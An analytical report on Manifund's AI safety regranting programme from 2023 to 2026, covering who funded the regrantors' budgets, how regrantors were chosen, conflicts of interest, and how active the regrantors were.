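# Manifund's AI safety regrantors, 2023 to 2025: who was chosen, with what budgets and whose money

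## What regranting is and how a Manifund regrant is made

Regranting is a form of charitable giving in which a donor provides money, an organisation splits it into budgets, and each budget goes to one person, the regrantor, who chooses what to fund. Manifund, a small US charity, has run a regranting programme every year since 2023. Most of its regrantors work in AI safety, the field that tries to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems, and most of their grants go to people and projects in that field.

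On what seems to be the earliest version of its programme page, Manifund wrote that regrantors decide "based on the objectives of the original donor". In a later version, Manifund replaced this with "their own expertise". Its practice was close to the later wording from the start. Manifund picked its first regrantors partly because they cared about preventing global catastrophes, but told them in its launch post that they could give to any cause they liked.

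### The Future Fund's programme and Manifund's version of it

Manifund took the idea from the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund attached to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Future Fund (2022) explained at the programme's launch that large funders do not always know about the best opportunities, and it hoped that part-time grantmakers with their own networks would find grants its staff would miss. It first invited 21 people, with budgets that would typically run from $250,000 to a few million dollars and lapse after six months. Staff screened each recommendation for possible harms, conflicts of interest and fit with the fund's tax-exempt status, and otherwise left the decision to the regrantor. The fund paid its regrantors according to the quality and volume of their grants and kept their names private. It shut down when FTX collapsed in November 2022.

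According to Manifund (2023), the Future Fund distributed roughly $100 million over six months, about fifty times the $2 million or so that Manifund planned to give out in the second half of 2023. But the *Future Fund* entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, gives around $100 million as the total for all the grants the fund ever made, and regranting was only one of the methods it tried. The Future Fund's regrantors therefore probably distributed less than Manifund's comparison implies, though Manifund still began with a small fraction of what the Future Fund had to spend.

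Manifund also changed the design by letting anyone donate to a regrantor's budget. Regrantors worked as volunteers. In the comments under Manifund's launch post, its cofounder Austin Chen said he suspected that the Future Fund's pay scheme had created bad incentives and looked bad, so Manifund would launch without one and reconsider later. Manifund also published who gave each grant, who received it, how much it was for and why it was made, whereas the Future Fund had hidden its regrantors' names. Chen thought there was perhaps a 30% chance that complaints would force Manifund to back away from this policy within a year. According to the latest version of the programme page, all grants are still public, and Manifund sends people with sensitive projects to other funders.

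Manifund grew out of Manifold Markets, a company whose users bet play money on future events. Manifold set up a charity in 2022 so that its users could turn their winnings into donations. According to Manifund's *OpenPhil Grant Application* (2023), the Manifund website followed in January 2023, at first for an experiment in which investors buy shares in charitable projects and are paid if the project later wins a prize. Manifund made regranting its focus in May 2023, after being introduced to an anonymous donor, D, who liked the Future Fund's approach and wanted to fund something similar. Chen's team already knew that approach because an offer from a Future Fund regrantor had started Manifold's first investment round.

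Very few people ran all this. In its review of 2023, Manifund counted one and a half staff: Rachel Weinberg, who built the website, full time, and Chen about half time. Chen also sat on the charity's three-person board. In April 2024 he left Manifold to concentrate on Manifund, as he announced under the name akrolsmir, in *Will I regret leaving Manifold?*

### From donation to payment

A regrant starts when a donor gives money to Manifold for Charity, Manifund's legal name. It is a US 501(c)(3) public charity, so the donor gets the usual tax advantages. Manifund then credits budgets to regrantors on its website. Donors can let Manifund divide the money, add to the budget of a regrantor they trust, or nominate a new regrantor. Manifund (2025) asked large donors for an extra 5% towards its running costs.

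Manifund expected most grants to begin with a conversation between regrantor and recipient. People looking for money can also post a project on the site and wait for a regrantor, or any other donor, to fund it. Manifold for Charity's *Process for selecting grantees* allows a regrantor to write up a proposal on a recipient's behalf, while ordinary donors can only choose among proposals that applicants have posted themselves.

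The regrantor names an amount and publishes an explanation. One of the larger recipients is Forethought, a research group that studies how the world should handle the arrival of superintelligent AI. The regrantor Neel Nanda wrote on Manifund's dashboard of regrants, *Where regrantors give*, that he had asked Forethought to apply. He gave $200,000 in February 2026. Four other regrantors added a total of $165,000, and three of the five explained their reasons in a public comment.

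Formally, the regrantor's decision is only a recommendation. Manifund holds the money and makes the grant. First the recipient signs an agreement to use the funds for charitable purposes. Manifund's staff then check that the grant is legal, benefits the public and fits the charity's mission, and they can refuse it for any reason. If they approve it, the money goes into the recipient's Manifund account, and the recipient withdraws it. In 2023 Manifund expected the process to take less than two weeks after the first conversation. By 2025 it was promising that, when needed, the money would reach the recipient's bank account less than a week after the recommendation.

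The regrantor chooses the grants, but an intermediary is still useful, largely because it handles the paperwork. Many of the grants pay for things like travel, a career change or an independent researcher's time, and the recipient is often not a registered charity. *Why self-fund your regranting*, Manifund's 2026 appeal to people who want to regrant their own money, advertises that Manifund supplies the legal cover such recipients need, gets the agreements signed and makes the bank transfers.

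No committee is involved at any step. One commenter on the launch post, who had worked with the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker that decides on applications by averaging several people's scores, said he did his best grantmaking in a team and suggested that regrantors might lead small teams of their own. Chen was open to collaboration but thought that for grants below about $20,000, speed mattered more than a second opinion. That trade-off is reasonable for a $5,000 travel grant but harder to defend for a $200,000 grant, although other regrantors do sometimes join in on larger grants, as they did with Forethought.

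### The limits on a regrantor's discretion

Manifund has never officially restricted regrants to AI safety. The grants from the 2025 budgets include small sums for work on organ donation and on the culling of male chicks. Manifund's limits concern who receives the money and how close they are to the regrantor, and it has reworded several of them over the years. The versions of the programme page are not reliably dated, but their order is fairly clear.

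| Subject | Earlier wording | Latest wording |
|---|---|---|
| For-profit recipients | Possible after due diligence | The same |
| Politics | No "donations to political campaigns" | "Generally" no donations to campaigns "or lobbying" |
| A regrantor's own projects | Allowed, with "more scrutiny" | Allowed "in certain circumstances", with "a more rigorous bar" |
| A regrantor's own salary | No separate rule | "Generally" not allowed |
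| Manifund's veto | For any reason, but it "will strongly defer" to regrantors | For any reason, but it expects "to often defer" |

Most of the edits give the regrantor less freedom, but the effect of the change to the rule on politics is less clear. Adding lobbying widens the rule, while "generally" softens it and, read literally, softens the ban on campaign donations too. The grant agreement is clearer. Recipients promise not to take part in any campaign for or against a candidate, with no exceptions. In almost all cases they also promise not to try to influence legislation. In the rare cases where Manifund removes that second promise, it has to keep its total lobbying within the limit that US tax law sets for a charity. So a regrantor could in principle fund some lobbying, but not a candidate.

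In 2023 Manifund invested $40,000 from two regrantors' budgets in Lantern Bioworks, a for-profit start-up working on a bacterium meant to prevent tooth decay. The investment would convert into shares. Manifund has since said that it prefers investments and loans to plain grants when the recipient is a company, especially for sums of $100,000 or more. Its general policy is to return any proceeds to the regrantor's account on the site, so a budget can in principle grow again if a company does well or repays a loan.

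The rules on a regrantor's own projects matter most to donors deciding whether to trust the programme, because Manifund chooses regrantors for their connections. Regrantors who know a field well will often know the applicants too, and may have mentored or worked with them. The latest wording covers projects that a regrantor advises or is "otherwise involved with", which is broader than the old phrase about "their own projects", but Manifund's staff still decide case by case. Some regrantors have been stricter than the rules. In 2023 Joel Becker had a conflict of interest with the recipient of a biosecurity grant, so he passed the opportunity to another regrantor and gave no money himself. Others have made the grant and declared the connection. When Lauren Mangla directed $50,000 to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong, she noted that her employer was working with Lightcone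 on new projects.

Manifund's staff had a different kind of conflict of interest. Chen and Weinberg, who married shortly before the public launch, each held a $50,000 budget in 2023. An anonymous commenter asked whether "corrupt" was too strong a word for giving one to Weinberg, who was young and had no record as a grantmaker. Chen replied that he had checked with the charity's board before hiring her, and that the two budgets existed mainly so that the people building the site would have to use it. He also invited critics to judge the grants themselves, which were public. This is an incomplete answer. Readers can inspect a grant after it is made, but the people checking regrants for conflicts of interest were Chen and Weinberg, who were also making regrants.

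### How to read the public record

In July 2026 Manifund's dashboard showed $5.1 million in regrants since the programme began, made by 22 regrantors in 331 grants to 201 projects. Manifund's home page lists $5.64 million in regrants, but does not give the number of regrants or regrantors. It also gives a total of $18 million for funding that has reached projects through Manifund by any route, so regranting accounts for a little under a third of the total.

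Each grant in these counts is one regrantor's contribution on one occasion, so Forethought counts as one project and five grants. The average of about $15,000 is a poor guide to the size of a grant, because amounts ranged from $50 to $200,000 in the 2025 budgets alone. A project's total can also include money from people who are not regrantors. Lightcone, for example, had raised $238,000 on the site, of which $135,000 came from regrantors. The count of 22 regrantors probably includes only those who have made at least one grant. Manifund has named more regrantors than that over the years, and three of the ten it first announced for 2025 have no entry in that year's index of grants.

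Manifund's posts do not always distinguish between money raised, budgets and money deployed. Money raised is what donors have given or promised for regranting. A budget is the most that one regrantor may recommend. Money deployed, Manifund's term, is what regrantors have already granted. For 2025 the three figures are close: $2.25 million raised at the time of the announcement, $2.1 million in budgets and $2.0 million deployed.

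In 2023, the regrantors' maximum budgets added up to more than the money available. Five regrantors had maximum budgets of about $400,000 each, or $2 million in all, but the pool behind them held $1.4 million. Another eleven had about $50,000 each, or $550,000 in all, with a pool of $400,000. Manifund had planned the smaller budgets expecting some people to spend little or nothing. When several of the regrantors with larger budgets recommended grants in the last weeks of the year, there was not enough money, and Manifund turned down two grants it would otherwise have approved.

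Even deployed money may not have been withdrawn from Manifund. Across all its programmes in 2023, Manifund took in $2.22 million and sent $2.06 million to projects, but recipients had withdrawn only $1.62 million by the time of its review. Manifund also uses the word "budget" loosely. *Regranting in 2026* (2026), its fundraising post, puts the "entire Manifund regranting budget to date" at $5.2 million, which is so close to the dashboard's total that it almost certainly means money granted.

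Finally, a grant's listed year can differ from the year it was made, because Manifund files each grant under the cycle whose budgets paid for it. The 2025 cycle runs from the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026. Regrantors get their budgets in spring and can take more than a year to spend them. About a third of the 146 grants listed under 2025 date from 2026, and they total more than $800,000. They include the largest grant of the 2025 cycle, $200,000 for Forethought.

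## Who paid for the budgets

Manifund has not named the donors who funded most of its regrantors' budgets. In 2023 an anonymous donor, D, provided nearly four fifths of the money, and most of the rest came from a general grant to Manifund. For 2024 and 2025, Manifund has disclosed the size of the pool but not its donors.

### 2023: D's gift and a general grant

D committed $1.5 million for 2023 and picked the five people who received large budgets. Manifund wrote in its review of 2023 that D wanted to fund "their own regrantors". In the same review, Manifund counted only $1.4 million in the pool for those five and did not explain the $100,000 difference. Manifund later asked large donors to contribute 5% towards running costs, which would account for $75,000 of the difference, but it has not said whether D paid this contribution.

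D seems to have had little involvement in the programme after that. When a commenter on Manifund's launch post suggested channels where donors could talk to their regrantors, Chen guessed that D had neither the time nor the interest, and thought weekly updates might suit D better. Manifund had told D in advance that Chen and Weinberg would hold budgets. One of the regrantors wrote in the comments on the launch post that a focus on AI safety was "sort of what the donor wanted". Apart from D's liking for the Future Fund's method, this remark is the main public clue to D's aims.

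In September D reviewed the grants made so far, judged them somewhat better than expected, and was open to paying for another year "pending other considerations". This is encouraging but weak evidence, because D had chosen most of the people under review, Manifund has not published D's criteria, and regrantors had not yet spent much of the money. In a funding application from about the same time, Manifund put its total commitments at roughly $0.8 million.

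Manifund thought five regrantors were too few, so it paid for eleven more itself. The $400,000 for their budgets came mainly from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). SFF organises grant rounds, funded mostly by Jaan Tallinn, a cofounder of Skype. In its published grants, SFF lists three to Manifund or Manifold Markets.

| SFF round | Organisation | Charity that received the money | Amount | Purpose |
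|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2022 | Manifold Markets | Rethink Charity | $343,000 | General support of Manifold Markets |
| First half of 2023 | Manifold Markets | Manifold for Charity | $1,241,000 | General support of Manifold Markets |
| 2024 | Manifund | Manifold for Charity | $90,000 | General support |

None of the three grants was specifically for regranting, and none matches the $0.4 million that Manifund reported raising from SFF. The most likely source is the 2023 grant, since Manifold for Charity received it and could have set aside about a third for Manifund, but Manifund has not published a split. SFF therefore supplied most of the small pool without, as far as its records show, having chosen to support regranting. Because general support grants leave the use up to the recipient, Manifund could spend the money on regranting and choose the regrantors itself, whereas D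 chose who got budgets from D's money. A big donor to a similar programme will probably want a say in who gets the budgets, and the organisers may need some unrestricted money to try out less obvious candidates.

Manifund had another $500,000 from the Future Fund, meant for the scheme that lets Manifold's users donate their winnings. After FTX collapsed, it was reluctant to spend this money on regrants. In the comments under the launch post, it wrote that it would pay for regrants from two other sources, and that the status of a third, almost certainly this one, was "in a bit of limbo". It had spent about $120,000 of that money on the donation scheme. It called the ethical questions "somewhat thorny" and mostly hoped to avoid them by raising money elsewhere.

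### The applications that failed

D's gift and the SFF money add up to the $1.9 million that Manifund called its initial budget in a 2023 comment. In the same comment, Manifund guessed that it could productively distribute another $1 million immediately, or $10 million in total by the end of the year. It had a backlog of people waiting for budgets, and it thought regrantors tended to find opportunities in proportion to the money they had. The guess looks too high in hindsight, because until the last couple of weeks of 2023 a large part of D's money seemed likely to go unspent.

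To get closer to that scale, Manifund asked Open Philanthropy for $5 million in unrestricted funding. Open Philanthropy, which became Coefficient Giving in late 2025, is the largest funder of AI safety. Manifund wanted to add regrantors with budgets of $50,000 to $400,000, raise the budgets of those who did well, and hire a full-time grantmaker to assess grants and regrantors. Part of the money would have gone to a larger trial of its prize-and-investment scheme. Manifund hoped to reach $10 million for the following year with help from SFF, Schmidt Ventures, the start-up accelerator Y Combinator and individual donors.

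The application to Open Philanthropy failed, as did a pitch for regranting money to Lightspeed Grants, a quick funding round run by Lightcone. Manifund has not published either funder's reasons. Open Philanthropy was always a poor fit, though, because Manifund's offer to help it "decentralize funding to other decisionmakers" meant asking an organisation with its own expert grantmakers to hand part of their job to outsiders. Manifund's later appeals are aimed at donors who care about AI safety but don't know the field well, and who therefore have more to gain from relying on someone else's judgement. At the end of 2023 Manifund still considered fundraising for regrantors the main constraint on the programme.

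### 2024 and 2025: known amounts, unknown donors

In early 2024, Manifund planned to launch a second round of regranting that April with $1.5 million, mainly for people with expertise in AI safety. This is the best first-hand figure for the year and comes from Manifund's *Meta Charity Funder Round 2 App*, a request for money to pay staff and run larger experiments. Manifund did not name a donor in the application.

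Later totals suggest that most of the planned money did arrive. The dashboard's total is $5.1 million. Subtracting the $2.0 million granted from the 2025 budgets leaves $3.1 million for the first two years. The 2023 pools held about $1.8 million, so roughly $1.3 million probably came from the 2024 budgets.

According to a machine-generated wiki, the 2024 pool was about $1.55 million for 13 regrantors, and most of it came from Coefficient Giving. The amount is plausible, but no primary source supports the claim about the donor. The wiki cites Manifund's page about its regranting programme, which doesn't name a donor or give the size of a pool. The version of that page from early 2025 doesn't name a donor either.

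D is at least as good a candidate. The planned $1.5 million matches what D gave in 2023, and D had been open to renewing. But a match between round numbers is weak evidence, and Manifund has not said whether D renewed. SFF's published grants can't have been the main source, because its $90,000 for 2024 would have covered only 6% of the pool, even if none of it had gone to salaries.

Manifund did not name the source of the $2.25 million for 2025. It probably came from more than one donor, since Manifund's announcement refers to "our donors". Manifund wrote that they "aren't excited to funge against OpenPhil dollars", meaning that they didn't want to pay for things Open Philanthropy would otherwise have funded. This suggests that Open Philanthropy did not supply much of the money. SFF lists nothing for Manifund in its 2025 or 2026 rounds, although Tallinn could have given by another route.

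Manifund's later posts haven't settled who the donors were. A 2026 post described the external donors of the past three years as "less enmeshed in AI safety" than the regrantors. That fits wealthy individuals better than a specialist foundation, but the description is promotional and covers only a typical donor, so it can't rule anyone out.

### Anonymous donors and public grants

Manifund has been open about regrants, but it has never disclosed whose money the regrantor was spending. The Future Fund was generally less open about its regrants, but everyone knew the money came from FTX.

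Manifund's arrangement is defensible. Donors do not choose the grants and cannot block them, so anyone who wants to criticise a grant can address the regrantor who made it. Some donors would presumably give less, or nothing, if their names were public. Manifund was short of donors for regranting in 2023 and needed even those who wanted to stay anonymous.

The case for anonymity is weaker for D than for a donor who only adds money to the pool, because D picked the five people who controlled most of the 2023 money. Some of those five worked at AI companies. There is no sign that D had ties to those companies, to the regrantors or to the groups they funded, but outsiders can't check this and have to rely on Manifund's word. Manifund could reduce this problem, without naming donors, by stating which regrantors a donor nominated and whether the donor had relevant interests.

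Anonymity also makes it harder to judge what the programme adds. Manifund argues that public grant records help other funders find gaps, and knowing the source of the money would be useful for the same reason. If Coefficient Giving paid for the 2024 budgets, regranting was another way to distribute the largest funder's money that year. If D or other individuals paid, regranting probably brought some new money into the field.

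### What Manifund offers donors

Manifund says on its *Ways to give* page that it uses general donations to bring in new regrantors and raise the budgets of those with strong records. A donor who wants more control can put money in a Manifund account and divide it among regrantors or projects. Manifund has offered the option of nominating a regrantor mainly to larger donors. In 2023, it invited donors to designate their own regrantors if they had at least $100,000 to give that year. By early 2025, it was offering to work on nominations with donors giving about $50,000 or more.

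Manifund gives donors no veto over the grants made by the regrantors they fund, because it thinks the extra coordination would take up everyone's time without making the grants much better. It advises people to choose projects themselves if they have strong views on which are best and time to evaluate them.

Manifund charges a 5% fee, which it has described in two ways. On *Ways to give*, Manifund says it may use up to 5% of a general donation, so at least $95,000 of a $100,000 gift would reach regrantors. In 2025 it asked large donors to pay an extra 5%, so the same gift would cost $105,000 and the full $100,000 would go to grants. The 2025 figures are consistent with the second version. If the $2.25 million raised included the extra 5%, about $2.14 million was left for budgets, close to the $2.1 million on Manifund's dashboard.

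Manifund prefers charging 5% to raising its running costs separately because it sees the charge as a test of whether donors value the service. If they don't think it is worth 5%, perhaps Manifund should stop providing it. But 5% of the 2025 pool is only about $110,000. In early 2024 Manifund was looking for $500,000 to pay four or five staff and run larger experiments. Covering that from the 5% alone would have required about $10 million a year in regranting donations. The test makes sense in principle, but as long as other grants pay for part of the work, donors' willingness to pay 5% can't show that the work is worth its full cost. Organisers of a similar programme should plan for a separate operating budget, at least until their pool is much larger.

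### Why small donors gave to projects instead

Manifund had hoped that regrantors who made good grants would attract further donations to their budgets, but donors added very little to them in 2023. About forty individuals gave a total of $95,000 to projects on the site, including $25,000 from one donor for an independent AI safety researcher. Joel Becker, a regrantor, saw only Cullen O'Keefe donate to budgets, and most of that money went to Becker's own budget.

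Manifund reported the result but didn't really explain it. Part of the reason is probably that visitors to the site could read a proposal, see what a regrantor thought of it and put $500 straight into the project without going through the regrantor. People willing to browse proposals are also likely to want to choose one. In the first year, regrantors had few past grants to be judged on, and several had plenty of unspent money, so a small addition to their budgets would have made little difference.

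Manifund still lets anyone donate to a regrantor, but its appeals for 2025 and 2026 target people who give $50,000 or more a year. It describes regrantors to these donors as part-time programme officers, which is more convincing to someone who would otherwise have to hire one.

### The 2026 appeal and regrantors who pay for themselves

Manifund set two fundraising targets for 2026. It wrote that with $2 million it could repeat something like the 2025 programme, with 10 to 15 regrantors starting at $100,000 each and more money for those making exciting grants. With $5 million it would give $200,000 each to 15 proven regrantors and $50,000 each to 20 others. Those starting budgets total $4 million, which would leave about $1 million for increases.

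The appeal relies heavily on one early success. In 2023 four regrantors gave $143,000 to Timaeus, a research group that has since merged into an organisation with a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Manifund calculated that if the $143,000 had bought a stake, that stake would now be worth $7.6 million, more than all regrants to date. No donor owns such a stake or will get money back, and Manifund picked the example with hindsight. The calculation fairly illustrates how much one early grant can matter, but donors can't use it to predict what the next $2 million will achieve.

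Manifund has not announced how much it raised. In a follow-up post, *Who we'd like as regrantors*, it still wrote "If we raise $2m", so it had apparently not reached the lower target by then. It had also changed its plan for that money, and now wanted to give $50,000 to each of 34 people, a total of $1.7 million. Not all of them had agreed to take part.

Manifund is also asking some regrantors who have worked at AI companies to pay for part of their own budgets. Many of its best regrantors have this background, and it expects a lot of money from Anthropic and OpenAI to reach AI safety soon. It says it piloted the idea with a programme of very small grants run by Leo Gao. People with at least $50,000 to donate in 2026 can also join as fully self-funded regrantors.

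Larger funders already use Manifund in a similar way. Jueyan Zhang of AISTOF, a fund for AI safety projects, arranged investments of $400,000 in Equistamp and $350,000 in Seldon, and a $400,000 loan to Ink & Switch. Manifund's dashboard doesn't list any of the three among the 2025 regrants, so Manifund seems to count at least some of this money separately.

People who spend only their own money are donors using Manifund's services, even if Manifund calls them regrantors, because nobody has delegated a budget to them. Budgets funded partly by the regrantor and partly by outside donors are closer to the original model. This arrangement would let the same amount of outside money support more grantmaking, and outside donors might like to see regrantors risk some of their own money. But it would also favour people who have already made money in AI, and Manifund would have to report the two sources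 separately to show how much outside donors had entrusted to its regrantors.

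## How regrantors were chosen

A person can get a Manifund budget in three ways: a donor picks them, Manifund invites them, or they apply. All three routes opened in 2023. For 2025, Manifund again took applications and let donors nominate people. Other donors prefer to choose an existing regrantor. Guillem Lajara, who was helping allocate the Future of the Planet fund, planned to pick one every three or four months based on recent grants, starting with Neel Nanda.

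### The two groups of 2023

D chose the regrantors with $400,000 budgets and Manifund chose those with $50,000 budgets, as Manifund confirmed in the comments under its launch post. D chose eminent people. Manifund called them "very well-credentialed folks with great judgement" in its review of the year. But it found that such people are busy, and that $400,000 was too little to make active grantmaking worth much of their time.

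Manifund added a second group because it thought more regrantors would discuss grants more and fund a wider range of work. Choosing this group itself also let Manifund bet on unusual people. It called its approach "hits-based delegating", after "hits-based giving", in which a funder accepts many failed grants for the sake of a few big successes. Manifund gave budgets to a wide variety of people, many with little or no record as grantmakers.

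In the comments under the launch post, Chen said Manifund might prefer people without much grantmaking experience, because senior grantmakers can usually find money for a good project elsewhere. That summer, he asked Lightspeed Grants for $500,000, about 60% of it for new regrantors, but the pitch was unsuccessful. He wanted the freedom to choose "unusual/offbeat individuals", including people with no connection to effective altruism. He also hoped that some would become full-time grantmakers at established organisations, and thought that finding three or four such people might justify the whole programme.

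### The 2023 applications

Manifund offered applicants either a budget or a listing on its site so that other people could donate to them. The listings were worth little because donors gave almost nothing to regrantors' budgets that year.

Two solid applications arrived within twelve hours of the launch. After a week Manifund had received 15, accepted two and shortlisted four. The first two regrantors chosen by application were Renan Araujo and Joel Becker. Araujo helped start new projects at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, and had contacts in Southeast Asia, India and South America who could lead to grants that other funders would miss. Becker had run several effective altruism projects, knew many people in the movement, and was the most profitable forecaster on Manifold. Manifund later approved two other applicants, Nuño Sempere and Ryan Kidd, co-director of MATS, a programme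 that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors.

Manifund put other promising candidates on a waiting list, including experts in catastrophe preparedness, EU AI policy and campaigning for a moratorium on AI. It wrote that it was still trying to raise money for them, and invited donors interested in those causes to get in touch. Later in 2023, Manifund was getting about one strong new application a week.

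Manifund already knew at least one person who applied through its open application. Becker writes in *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor* that Chen had taken part in a fellowship programme Becker used to run, and seemed to agree that Becker was good at selecting people. This was relevant evidence, but few applicants could have offered anything similar.

### The criteria for 2025

When Manifund announced the 2025 regrantors, it published four criteria, the first of which was taste in projects and people. It compares regranting to angel investing and hiring, which both depend on recognising talent early, and it looks for people who have been "early and right" before. It also advises regrantors to judge the person more than the idea. Outsiders can't easily check who meets the taste criterion, because Manifund does not say what counts as having been right.

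The second criterion is capacity. Manifund wants people who will look for grant opportunities themselves, get to know recipients and support them afterwards. Ideally they spend at least five hours a month talking to recipients and writing up grants. It helps if their job already brings them leads, for example because they are "more of a manager than a researcher". Five hours a month isn't much for a budget of $100,000 or more, but after 2023 Manifund could not assume that regrantors would put in that much time.

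Manifund also wants regrantors who extend the coverage of AI safety funding, since people with different contacts will notice different opportunities. It thinks about four kinds of coverage:

- places, such as the San Francisco Bay Area, Washington, London and China
- subjects, such as testing AI systems, studying their inner workings, policy and field-building
- types of organisation, such as AI companies, think tanks, start-ups and charities
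- competing AI companies, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Coverage depends on the whole group, so a strong candidate could in principle lose out to a weaker one with rarer contacts. Of those three companies, only DeepMind had a current employee among the first ten regrantors for 2025. Ethan Perez of Anthropic joined later.

The last criterion is that a regrantor should not already have easy access to funding. People who make grants for a living, or who can recommend projects to rich donors, could often get a project funded without Manifund's help, so giving them a budget changes less. Manifund said it mostly did not invite existing grantmakers.

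### Aidan O'Gara and the looser wording of 2026

Manifund made an exception for Aidan O'Gara, who already made grants at Longview, which advises large donors. It argued that a personal budget would let him take risks that Longview might not want to endorse publicly. He could also make small grants quickly, whereas Longview rarely considered anything under $200,000. Manifund added that grantmaking may improve with practice, in which case experienced grantmakers would achieve more with the same budget.

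This reasoning is sound, because the test is whether a particular grant would have happened anyway, and working at Longview would not have helped O'Gara fund a $10,000 project. But he seems not to have used the budget. In July 2026 Manifund listed no grants by him for the 2025 cycle, and it has not explained why. He may not have wanted to assess more grants as a volunteer after doing it all day at work.

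In 2026 Manifund extended the exception to professional grantmakers in general. In its list of desired regrantors, it said it was keen to invite staff from Coefficient Giving, Longview and another funder, Macroscopic, because even they find projects that are too small, too odd or too far off topic for their employers. It still leaned towards people with fewer other ways to make grants.

Manifund also shortened its criteria to "taste, dealflow, and hustle", and now asks for at least one of the three, preferably more. Dealflow means the opportunities that reach someone through work and contacts, and hustle seems to mean the energy to find more. Manifund would still ideally like five hours a month from each regrantor, but it now thinks that even quite busy people can be great regrantors, especially if their jobs bring them good opportunities. It also doesn't want to exclude people for being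 contrarian or controversial, because regranting is supposed to spread decisions among people who think differently.

The new wording gives Manifund more freedom to invite people it likes, but it excludes almost no one. A famous researcher with excellent taste but no spare time would qualify. Three of the first ten regrantors for 2025 made no grants, so organisers of a similar programme might do better to keep the time commitment and ask candidates to agree to it.

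### Known names, unknowns and managers

In its review of 2023, Manifund rated its own small regrantors 8 out of 10 and D's large regrantors 7. It thought the large regrantors made fewer grants and talked less to other regrantors. Its figures show a smaller gap in average grants per person than that suggests. Each group initiated an average of one grant per person. The large regrantors supported 15 grants, or three each, and the small ones 41, or nearly four each. But Evan Hubinger made nine grants, so the other four large regrantors were much less active than the average small one, though their budgets were about eight times as large.

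Chen described other advantages of well-known regrantors in comments he added to his colleague Jesse Richardson's 2025 review of past regrants, *What makes a good "regrant"?* He wrote that busy people are usually busy because they are competent and well connected, and that famous ones make fundraising easier and make the programme "seem more legit". Chen didn't want to give this too much weight. Donors should probably give it even less, since a regrantor's fame is a poor guide to how much time they will spend looking for grants.

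Becker is Manifund's main example of a less connected person who did well. In its 2026 appeal, Manifund said he started as a regrantor in 2023 and by 2025 was on the technical staff of METR, which tests what AI systems can do. Manifund chose this example with hindsight, and it has not written a similar account of the people who withdrew or did nothing. Becker went into research, so he isn't one of the full-time grantmakers Chen hoped to find. Manifund's 2026 descriptions of its other former regrantors don't mention any full-time grantmakers either.

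Becker's account casts some doubt on the reasons for choosing him. He had expected his large professional network to be his advantage. Of the eight grants he lists, only one came from asking that network for recommendations, and only one other came from private knowledge he would have had anyway. He guessed that in-person conversations matter more than the network itself, and he had spent much of 2023 rather isolated. So an organiser might learn more by asking candidates which projects they have recently come across than by asking how many people they know.

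The 2025 cycle gives some support to the preference for managers over researchers. Kidd, who runs MATS, made 38 of the 146 grants. Thomas Larsen, a researcher, made five, and Richard Ngo, an independent researcher, made three. But Becker made eleven while working at METR, and one of Ngo's three was for $100,000. Managers probably see more opportunities, but the number of grants doesn't measure whether they choose better ones. A researcher who makes a few large grants in their own speciality may be just as useful.

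### Inside knowledge and conflicts of interest

Manifund wants regrantors to use their private knowledge. Hubinger had mentored Jesse Hoogland before funding the project Hoogland led, which became Timaeus. Richardson calls this "the sweet spot for regranting", because a donor can find out that Hubinger is an expert but can't know what he knows about Hoogland. Adam Gleave also gave $10,500 to Matthew Farrugia-Roberts, whom he had mentored and still worked with. In its 2025 announcement, Manifund said it preferred Hubinger's grants to his own MATS mentees over his grant to MATS itself, because the mentees had less money and visibility.

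These relationships can also distort judgement. A mentor may overrate a former student or benefit from the student's success, and equally good people whom no regrantor has met are at a disadvantage. Public explanations help readers spot a mentor's bias, but not the people who were overlooked. Regrantors can also limit their own influence by providing only part of a project's funding. Kidd did this on one project, partly to leave room for other donors, and listed several of his positions that could create a conflict of interest. Partial funding limits a regrantor's influence if the project needs the rest of the money and someone else has to be convinced to provide it.

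Regrantors who lead organisations have an even stronger conflict of interest. Dan Hendrycks, who heads the Center for AI Safety, gave $250,000 to a new platform it runs for writing about AI safety, and became the platform's editor-in-chief. Richardson thought this was a reasonable use of money but a poor use of regranting. Donors who value Hendrycks's organisation can give to it directly, and those who want his opinion of other people's work don't get it from a grant like this.

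Hendrycks disputed the example, saying that the platform was only a couple of weeks old and that his earlier grant for WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge in AI models, was similar but had been around long enough to show results. This is a fair defence of the grant's quality, but it doesn't address Richardson's point about what the donor was paying for. Before giving budgets to the heads of organisations, organisers could ask them how much they expect to spend on their own projects.

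Manifund has rules for regrantors' conflicts of interest but has not published any for its own conflicts when selecting regrantors. Besides giving budgets to its own two staff in 2023, it lent $300,000 to AltX, a trading firm belonging to Marcus Abramovitch, one of the regrantors it had chosen. Its 2026 wish list includes Linchuan Zhang, who once made an early grant to Manifold Markets and whom Chen had named as a reference in the Lightspeed application. Manifund disclosed the loan and admitted that it "might be biased" about Zhang. Both may well be good choices, but with such a small team, asking an outsider to review candidates with ties to the staff would be a simple precaution.

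### Grantees who became regrantors

Manifund says many of its 2025 regrantors started as recipients of its grants, and names Tamay Besiroglu, Lisa Thiergart and Marius Hobbhahn. It likens them to founders who sell a start-up and then invest in the next generation. It also describes a regranting budget as something like a reward for past good work. At least two other 2025 regrantors, Gavin Leech and Ethan Perez, had benefited from earlier regrants.

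| Regrantor | Earlier regrants | Grants made in the 2025 cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Tamay Besiroglu | To Epoch AI, including $200,000 for a benchmark | None |
| Lisa Thiergart | For work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute | None |
| Marius Hobbhahn | $335,000 to Apollo Research | 10, about $83,000 |
| Gavin Leech | $9,000 for a review of AI safety research | 9, about $168,000 |
| Ethan Perez | $400,000 for computing and other costs of projects he mentored | 2, about $110,000 |

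Three of the five used their budgets, so people whose own grants succeeded don't always become active regrantors. People who have just built an organisation tend to be short of time, as Manifund acknowledged in 2026 when it called founders a "tricky" category. It still put several more former recipients, including Hoogland, on its wish list that year.

Doing good work with a grant is also different from choosing good grants, and Manifund had doubts about one of the grants behind these appointments. Richardson listed the $200,000 for Epoch, a research group that studies AI progress, among three regrants that were not such a good fit for the programme. Epoch had disclosed little about the benchmark and already had large funders, and he worried that the benchmark might speed up AI development. According to an editor's note in the same passage, Manifund had asked Besiroglu to be a regrantor.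 That invitation doesn't fit well with the idea that budgets were rewards for successful regrants, though Manifund did not consider the grant bad, and Epoch's wider record may have been reason enough to invite him.

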